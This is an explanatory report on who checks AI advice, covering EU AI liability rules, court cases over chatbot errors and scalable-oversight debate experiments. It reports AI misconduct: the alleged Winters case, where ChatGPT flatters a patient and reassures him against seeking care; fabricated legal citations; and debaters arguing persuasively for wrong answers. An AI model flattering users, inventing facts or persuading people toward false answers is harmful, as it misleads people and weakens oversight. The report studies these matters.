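Nobody has to comply with these oversight duties yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It rewrote Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

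- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the duties partly so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply. This is reasonable, because "effective" oversight is hard to design for when no standard specifies how many errors an overseer should catch. But patients are already using these systems, and the postponed duties won't protect them in the meantime. The Act also has a grace period that lets systems already on the market by the relevant date avoid the new duties until their design changes significantly.

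### Compensation after the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim against the manufacturer, but it does not require anyone to check advice beforehand. The prospect of such claims may encourage manufacturers to look for errors. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A free chatbot from a commercial company can be covered.

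An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This would be very difficult for a patient who has no access to the model, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

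The directive also gives disclaimers less weight than American device law does. A court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so a statement that a chatbot is not for diagnosis would not decide the case on its own. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract either, so terms that limit damages, like Doctronic's in Utah, would not protect them from a claim under the directive.

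It is less certain that a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. The recitals to the directive, which explain its purpose, state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court decided under the old directive that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

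A chatbot's mistakes are probably different from the newspaper's, because the software itself produces them, while the newspaper's error came from the author and not from any fault in the paper or ink. A chatbot company could still argue that its answers are information too. Courts have yet to decide this, and a patient who wants compensation may have to pay for the lawsuit that settles it.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A person who only loses money has no claim under it. This excludes someone who pays a debt they never owed because of a chatbot's script, and a shop owner who loses profit on a bad discount.

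A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these people with claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses, or with a complaint about how a hospital used an AI, must therefore rely on national laws, which differ between countries and often require them to prove fault.

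### Arguments for lighter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that people without a doctor may have nothing better than a chatbot. A rule that keeps a fairly good system off the market, or makes it refuse medical questions, protects these people from the system's mistakes but leaves them to rely on their own judgment, which can also be wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but its concern may still be valid.

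Cost is a weaker objection to device rules for large companies than for small ones. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects to applying these rules to wellness chatbots partly because registration costs $11,423 a year. For a service with a million users, that is about one cent per user. The larger expense is collecting evidence before sale and monitoring the product afterwards. OpenAI or Google could easily afford this, but a charity that runs a chatbot for a few hundred village health workers might give up. Uniform rules could therefore leave the market to the largest companies.

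A third objection is that advice is speech, which the US Constitution protects from most regulation. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A chatbot company can argue that its answers should not be treated more strictly.

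The comparison with a book is imperfect because a book gives every reader the same text, while a health chatbot, according to the Petrie-Flom article, fits its answer to one person's records. That makes the answer more like a doctor's advice and gives the reader more reason to act on it. The court in the mushroom case also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that tells a patient whether to call an ambulance is arguably more like a chart than a book.

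### Arguments for stricter rules

People with the least money and experience may be the most exposed to a chatbot's mistakes. The Petrie-Flom piece argues that inexperienced or disadvantaged users are more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that produce errors, and have a reason to believe an answer that saves them a doctor's bill. It offers little evidence for this, but the Oxford trial does show that people often leave out important symptoms. If the piece is right, the people who gain better access also face greater danger, so access alone is a poor reason to leave a chatbot unregulated.

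Developers are also better placed than anyone else to find the errors. American doctors' groups made this argument to the FDA about generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups have an interest in avoiding blame, but their point is even stronger when no doctor is involved, because a patient at home can't evaluate the tool and the developer is the only other party.

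Rules could be stricter without requiring the FDA to approve every chatbot before it discusses health. A regulator could require the largest providers to test their systems with untrained users, publish how often the systems wrongly advise people to stay at home, and have independent clinicians regularly read a sample of health conversations. Legislators could base these duties on how many people ask a system about their health, whatever its maker says it is for. A company with millions of such users could then not avoid the duties with a disclaimer, while a charity's pilot would be spared most of the cost. A US court might still treat compulsory publication as a burden on speech, but it would be a smaller burden than a rule about what the chatbot may say.

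## Court cases over AI advice that proved wrong

Where no law requires anyone to check an AI's advice beforehand, a court may have to decide who pays for a mistake. A Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong advice. American courts have penalised people without lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented. In California, a man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded him to stay at home until a blood clot nearly killed him.

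### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, someone who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because it does not accept claims after travel.

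Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the dispute for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada was careless in giving it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
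- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this argument "remarkable" and found that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page saying that the policy did not cover completed travel. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

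Checking would have helped Moffatt to some extent. A customer who read both answers would have noticed the contradiction and could have asked an employee before buying a ticket. But it would take more work for every customer to check every answer than for Air Canada to correct the chatbot once. The ruling makes the airline responsible for that work.

Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the ruling does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That hardly matters to a customer, who can't see how a chatbot works. The simplicity of the case matters more. The airline knew its own refund policy, Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, and the loss was the difference between two fares. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract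 terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have won.

### People without lawyers who cite invented cases

Users can be held responsible when they pass an AI's mistake on to someone else. This often happens to people who represent themselves in court and file arguments written by a chatbot that cite nonexistent cases.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases in the database. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of these, or 59%, and lawyers for most of the rest. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected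 or confirmed cases in Britain.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about invented cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties. If AI use is nearly as common elsewhere, a few hundred cases a quarter is a small share of the total.

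The database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Invented cases are among the easiest errors to notice, because anyone who looks them up will find nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. A litigant who loses because of a bad argument based on real cases will probably never appear in the database, and may blame the judge rather than the AI's advice.

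### How courts treat a lack of training

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The official notes to the rule list legal training among the things a judge may consider when choosing a penalty, so a lack of training can reduce the punishment but doesn't remove the duty to check.

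Recent decisions roughly fit this pattern. An April 2026 copy of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions dated between 2 and 22 April, nearly all of them American:

| Outcome | People representing themselves | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or reprimand | 15 | 4 |
| No penalty recorded | 8 | 4 |
| Order to explain the error | 2 | 6 |
| Court rejected the filing, with no payment | 2 | 0 |
| Order to pay money | 2 | 4 |
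| Court dismissed the case | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer removed from the case | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 19 |

Only 2 of the 31 people representing themselves had to pay, compared with 4 of the 19 lawyers. Six lawyers still had to explain themselves, so more may have paid later. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 Americans without lawyers who faced financial penalties between mid-2023 and March 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by June the database had 1,058 American cases, about 60% of them from people without lawyers. Most of these people clearly did not pay a fine.

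Citing cases invented by AI can lead to penalties of thousands of dollars. In *Obi v. Cook County*, a federal court in Illinois set a penalty of $9,750 and later reduced it to about $5,000. In *Hulvat v. Gumina*, an Illinois appeals court ordered a litigant to pay $3,178. Courts can also dismiss the case, which can hurt the litigant more than a fine. The Oregon Court of Appeals dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to a decision of the state's utility regulator because the filing cited invented cases. In *Najafpir v. Wells Fargo*, a federal court in California permanently dismissed a claim, though the database doesn't show how much the invented case contributed to the dismissal.

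It is fair to expect people without legal training to do some checking. Looking up a case by name takes a few minutes, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. In 29 of the 31 April decisions about people without lawyers, the filing contained something invented, usually a case. But 12 of the filings also misrepresented a case or a legal rule, and people without legal training lack the skill to catch that kind of error, because it requires reading a judgment and understanding what it decided.

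AI-assisted filings can mislead judges too, at least briefly. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better filings from people without lawyers since they began using AI. But she also described one that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until she found that the cases it cited did not exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

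Unlike a patient at home, a litigant has expert readers. The judge and the opposing lawyer both read the filing, and the lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes. But neither is there to help the litigant, and by the time they find an invented case, the litigant has already filed it and may have lost the judge's trust. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who calls it a scandal that AI tools have harmed the cases of so many people who cannot afford a lawyer. None of the April penalties fell on the companies that made the tools.

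### How often people check legal advice

Most legal disputes never reach a judge. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026 in which people described using AI for a real legal problem. In 77% of these accounts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document.

Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned an independent check, such as comparing the advice with an official source, a professional or another AI model. In 15 accounts, the user asked several models, and one user made them "argue with each other". In 30 accounts (19.6%), people posted the advice on Reddit and asked for comments before acting. At least about 63% of the accounts mentioned neither kind of check.

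Asking a second model is sensible for a lay user, because if the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models can make the same mistake.

People who ask Reddit mostly get the opinions of other lay users. Of 4,993 replies from people, only 77 mainly offered the view of a lawyer or other professional. In legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but these forums produced only about one reply in 20. Almost all the discussion took place in forums about AI tools, where 11% of replies discussed the substance. Many replies there questioned whether the story was genuine rather than whether the advice was right.

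Owens and colleagues do not count who caught each error, but their examples suggest which errors people catch. One lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten cases cited in a motion. Another user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the AI had invented a court's address. Both errors conflict with a simple fact, whereas a tenant would find it much harder to notice a wrong account of their rights.

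Owens and colleagues report about 20 favourable accounts for every unfavourable one, but their breakdown of disputes by type of opponent implies about 53 favourable accounts and 5 unfavourable ones, which is closer to 11 to 1. Both ratios probably overstate how well the AI's advice worked, because people like to post about their victories, and someone who accepted a poor settlement because of bad advice may think it was a good one. People reported a favourable outcome in half of their disputes with individuals who had no lawyer, but in only 26% of disputes with individuals who had one. Disputes that involve lawyers may be harder, but lawyers may also be more likely to check the other side's legal claims. For example, one landlord reportedly waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law, whereas a lawyer might have checked whether the letter was right.

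The study can't show how often people check, because someone may have phoned an advice charity and not mentioned it. The true share is therefore probably higher than 17.3%, at least among people who post on Reddit.

### The allegations in Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The following account comes from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI*, and no court has tested it. Winters has two master's degrees but no medical training. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He alleges this sequence:

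- **October 2024:** Winters asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb. It listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider.
- **February and March 2025:** ChatGPT interpreted his blood test and gave him doses for supplements. Its advice to see a professional became less frequent.
- **4 June:** He had a sudden dizzy spell. ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing but concluded that his vital signs were normal.
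- **8 June:** A worse spell forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Paramedics examined him and told him that he appeared stable. ChatGPT later gave him a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.
- **The next five weeks:** Winters stayed mostly in a recliner, with ChatGPT's encouragement. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".
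- **13 July:** A few hours after ChatGPT told him that a tender groin was "not something dangerous", he had a massive pulmonary embolism, caused by clots in both lungs.

According to the complaint, hospital doctors concluded that Winters had developed the embolism because he had moved so little, and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

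Winters claims that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn him of its dangers. He brings each claim under both negligence, which requires him to show that OpenAI was careless, and strict product liability, which does not.

Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. California licenses doctors because patients cannot judge medical advice for themselves, and he uses the licensing law to support another negligence claim. If a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed, a California court can presume that the company was careless unless the company proves otherwise. He also relies on a second law, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. That part looks weaker because, according to the complaint, the law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism.

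No court seems to have ruled on any of these claims yet. OpenAI's public position is clearer from an earlier suit, filed against it in May 2026 by the mother of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose. She alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that a later version recommended a dangerous combination. She also claims defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that it has since improved the system's responses in sensitive situations.

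A later improvement does not excuse an earlier harm, though it may affect what a court orders OpenAI to change. The statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for care amounts to an argument about disclaimers.

### What a disclaimer is worth

According to the complaint, ChatGPT displayed the warning "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a warning is of little use to a lay user. Winters could not examine his own lungs, and the warning did not explain how to check whether his dizziness came from his nerves or from a clot.

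Advice to see a doctor is different, because most people can follow it even if they understand nothing about their illness. It is less useful to someone who can't afford the appointment. Winters received such advice in October 2024, which helps OpenAI. But that advice concerned a numb thigh, and eight months later he allegedly received repeated assurances about different and more serious symptoms. When a general warning conflicts with a specific reassurance, a lay user will naturally follow the reassurance, because it is about their own case.

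The same problem arose in Moffatt's case, where the chatbot gave a clear answer and the correction was on a linked page. Rivers decided that the link did not make up for the wrong answer. A court that followed this reasoning would give little weight to a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen if the conversation above contradicted it.

Winters still has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. OpenAI can point out that his family and his church urged him to get medical care, and that his wife is a registered nurse. If he ignored all of them, a larger label might not have helped either. He will probably answer that ChatGPT was the adviser he trusted, and that it gave him reasons to discount everyone else. A warning from ChatGPT when he described his symptoms might have persuaded him even though the others did not.

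### Whether the user's own fault should count

California courts reduce a person's compensation by their share of the blame, even in product liability cases, so a jury could find Winters partly responsible and still compensate him. If it put his losses at $1 million and his share of the blame at 30%, he would receive $700,000.

The airline ruling and the penalties for invented cases treat a failure to check AI advice differently because different people were harmed. Moffatt did not have to click on a link to check the chatbot's answer, but courts punish people without lawyers who could have looked up their cases and didn't. Moffatt was claiming from the company that had given the wrong answer. A litigant who files an invented case wastes the time of a judge and an opponent who never chose to rely on a chatbot, and it would be unfair to make them bear the consequences.

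The litigant might then have a claim against the AI company, as Moffatt had against the airline. But few people would hire a lawyer to recover a $3,000 penalty, and the company would point to its disclaimer and to the free tools for looking up cases, so the user would probably bear the loss.

A reasonable test of fault is whether the user skipped a check that an untrained person could have done and had reason to think of. By that test, people who file AI-invented cases in 2026 are usually at fault, because the problem is now well known. Someone who relies on a real case that the AI misinterpreted is much less at fault, and a patient who fails to recognise a wrong diagnosis is not at fault.

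Winters's case is harder to judge. He could not assess the diagnosis, but he could have gone to hospital, and several people told him to. However, paramedics had told him that he seemed stable, and he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to stay at home. A jury would have a good deal of sympathy for a patient who stayed at home because a doctor kept telling him to. If courts give less sympathy to people who trust a chatbot, they should at least explain why the company is allowed to design it to be trusted.

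### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Saved conversations make it easier to prove in these cases what was said. A patient and a doctor may remember an appointment differently, but a chat log records exactly what the user asked and what the AI answered. Moffatt's screenshot served as the same kind of record.

The log doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT's advice. Winters has two explanations for how the advice hurt him, and they need different evidence. One is that weeks in the recliner caused the clots. OpenAI can reply that he was too dizzy to move around much anyway. The other is that small clots were already causing the dizziness and ChatGPT's reassurance delayed their treatment. He needs to show that a doctor would have found those clots in June, although the paramedics did not. The two explanations are compatible only if small clots came first and lack of movement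 then made his condition worse.

Even a well-run court will miss some of the harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 100 people, and all of them are injured. With correct advice, 40 would have gone to a doctor in time and 60 would still have stayed at home. If nothing distinguishes one person from another, each can show only a 40% chance that the advice made the difference. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 100 would lose, although the chatbot caused 40 of the injuries. Individual evidence can change this. Someone who had packed a bag and asked the chatbot whether to go to hospital has a much better case than someone who never considered going.

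Some people harmed by AI advice don't know they have a claim. The Kenyan shop owners who lost profit by following AI advice could not have seen the loss without a control group. Courts are therefore most likely to hear about sudden and dramatic injuries, and a developer that responds only to lawsuits will learn little about small losses spread over many users.

### Product, service or speech

How a court classifies the advice determines what the injured person has to prove. If ChatGPT is a product, Winters can win without showing that anyone was careless. If it provides a service, he will normally have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. If its answers are protected speech, some of his claims may fail, much as the claim over the mushroom encyclopedia did.

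Winters argues that ChatGPT is a product and also that OpenAI used it to practise medicine, which sounds more like a service. American plaintiffs are allowed to argue alternatives like this. The product claim works better for his complaints about features such as ChatGPT's memory of his religious beliefs, its habit of agreeing with him and the lack of any mechanism to end a dangerous conversation, because these are design choices that affect every user. It works less well for a single wrong sentence about a tender groin, which is more like a mistake in a book.

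A federal ruling from May 2025 gives some support to this distinction. A judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was also not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling does not bind California courts.

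In California, a product's design is defective if it fails either of two tests. The first is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This suits lay users because it doesn't assume that they can evaluate the advice, but nobody knows what an ordinary consumer expects from a chatbot that carries a disclaimer. The second is whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. On this test, OpenAI can point to all the people ChatGPT correctly sent to a doctor. The court would need to know how often long conversations end in false reassurance, and OpenAI has most of that evidence. A lawsuit can force the company to produce it, which may help other patients more than the damages would.

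The licensing argument has spread to legal advice. In March 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that an insurer had sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. The insurer alleged that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. New York legislators were also considering a bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who broke the ban.

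Licensing laws are a blunt way to deal with wrong advice, because they restrict who may advise, whether or not the advice is right. This does little harm in a claim for damages, since a person who received good advice has no injury to claim for. But a ban can block good advice along with bad. Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way that users cannot get around. That would have prevented the reassurance he describes from June and July 2025, but also the October 2024 answer that told him when to seek medical attention.

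## Debate experiments with non-expert judges

A doctor, pharmacist or judge can catch an AI's mistake only if they know the right answer or can find it out. Researchers in scalable oversight are preparing for AI whose answers no human can check this way. If an AI proposes a drug that works by a mechanism no specialist understands, specialists will be in much the same position as a patient reading a chatbot's diagnosis.

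Researchers cannot directly test oversight on questions that no one can answer, because they could not tell whether the overseer was right. Instead, they choose questions that experts can answer, ask non-experts to supervise an AI on them, and mark the results against the experts' answers. They call this "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts stand in for future experts. The experiments also show how well ordinary people judge AI advice, though the researchers are not mainly interested in people such as patients or shop owners.

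### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They give each answer to a copy of the same AI model and tell both copies to persuade the judge.
3. Both copies write an opening argument. In later rounds, each can read what the other wrote and attack it.
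4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge, who knows less than the debaters, picks an answer.

If developers used debate for training, they would reward the winner, and the models would learn to argue in whatever way wins. Debate depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is true, a judge who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it when the other debater points it out. The premise could fail if the flaw takes too long to explain, or if the lie fits what the judge already believes.

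Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the model scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Early results were mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly help human judges answer hard reading questions. In 2023, debates worked when skilled humans argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models helped human judges, but that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

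In several of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and could win by quoting it. A chatbot that gives medical advice has an advantage over the patient because it knows more medicine, but it has no hidden text to quote.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

The largest recent test with human judges comes closer to that situation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The judges considered claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

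Each judge first chose between two general beliefs, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two specific claims. In this example, one claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to pick the second claim, which is false.

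Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two claims over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again. In the consultancy experiment, one copy argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions. The judges were not allowed to look anything up.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | rose from 58 to 68 |
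| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | rose from 57 to 73 |

Debate significantly improved judges' accuracy. Consultancy, in which judges heard only one side, did not, but it raised their confidence more than debate did.

The judges' 57.6% accuracy after debate looks less impressive next to the 50% expected from guessing. The debate judges started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues wanted about half of them to begin with a false general belief, to test whether debate corrects mistakes or creates them. The recruits already split fairly evenly, and where they didn't, the researchers randomly dropped people from the larger group. With only 92 judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be from 47% to 67%, which includes 50%.

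Two of the other experiments are comparable because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a plausible range of about 53% to 64% for the second figure. Debate therefore seems to make people only slightly better than guessing. The gains in the three groups were 16, 11 and 4 points, so the headline result is the largest of the three.

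The comparison with consultancy is also slightly unfair, because the consultancy judges started ten points higher and had fewer errors to correct. It is more informative to look at who changed their minds:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of mistakes as debate did. But nearly half of the judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it after consultancy, compared with about one in ten after debate. Hearing the other side helped mainly by giving judges who were already right a reason to keep their answer.

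People who started from a false general belief gained more from debate than those who started from a true one, but most of them were still wrong afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% in the other group. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. A patient already convinced that they have food poisoning is more like the first group, and may well remain convinced after hearing a good argument against it.

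In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. A debate that corrected someone's belief that supersonic aircraft don't exist, for example, should also have helped them answer other questions about supersonic aircraft. The debates may have helped in this way, but the experiment was too small to tell.

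The questions are also much simpler than those an overseer would face, since they ask for facts and none requires a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. One supposedly true claim is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a well-informed judge might reasonably object that printing tissue differs from printing a working organ.

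### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. They took people who had separately read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study.

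The difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72, so weighting by confidence may add nothing. Even with the better method, more than a third of the groups chose the wrong answer.

Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate. In the groups that did, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Lay users who take an AI's answer to friends or an online forum may similarly become more confident without becoming more accurate.

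Judges' confidence was still somewhat predictive of accuracy. Those who gave a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in that analysis. An organisation could accept confident judgments and send the rest to an expert. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 27.6% of the answers qualified, so the expert would have to review the other 72.4%.

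### When the AI is usually right

A consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually trying to get it right, and people reasonably expect this. That expectation can produce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how people supervise an AI when they know it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

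In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four.

Participants were right 55% of the time working alone and 71% of the time with the AI. They would have scored 75% by always copying its answers. Like the user in the earlier worked example, they rejected more good advice than bad.

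Each participant had one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. The other 120, or about 62%, agreed with the wrong answer. Participants agreed with right answers about 82% of the time, so their calibrated trust, the difference between the two rates, was about 20 points. This overstates how well they could judge the AI's answers, because in 20 of the 72 successes GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant noticed contradictions in the AI's replies, worked out the answer from them, or did both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible check for a lay user, but it will work less well as models become more consistent, and it fails completely against a model that is consistently wrong.

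Half the participants also read arguments from GPT-3.5 for both answers before they questioned it, which amounts to a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference was not significant. They did significantly better on the questions where the AI was wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it makes sense, because people who have seen only the AI's answer tend to look for reasons to believe it, and an opposing argument gives them a reason to consider the other answer.

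The second study gave people much more time, about 20 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, researching them online without using other AI tools. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so twenty minutes of research per question did no better than copying the AI's answers. The research also made both groups more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. This weakens the case for the common advice to look things up, although Lojban grammar and the law of evidence are probably harder to research than the cause of a rash.

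Recchia and colleagues also offer an explanation for a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better on difficult questions than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest. That works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

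### Using a weaker AI as the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like a trusted, weaker AI to judge a stronger one. A lay user might likewise want a second AI to tell them whether to believe the first.

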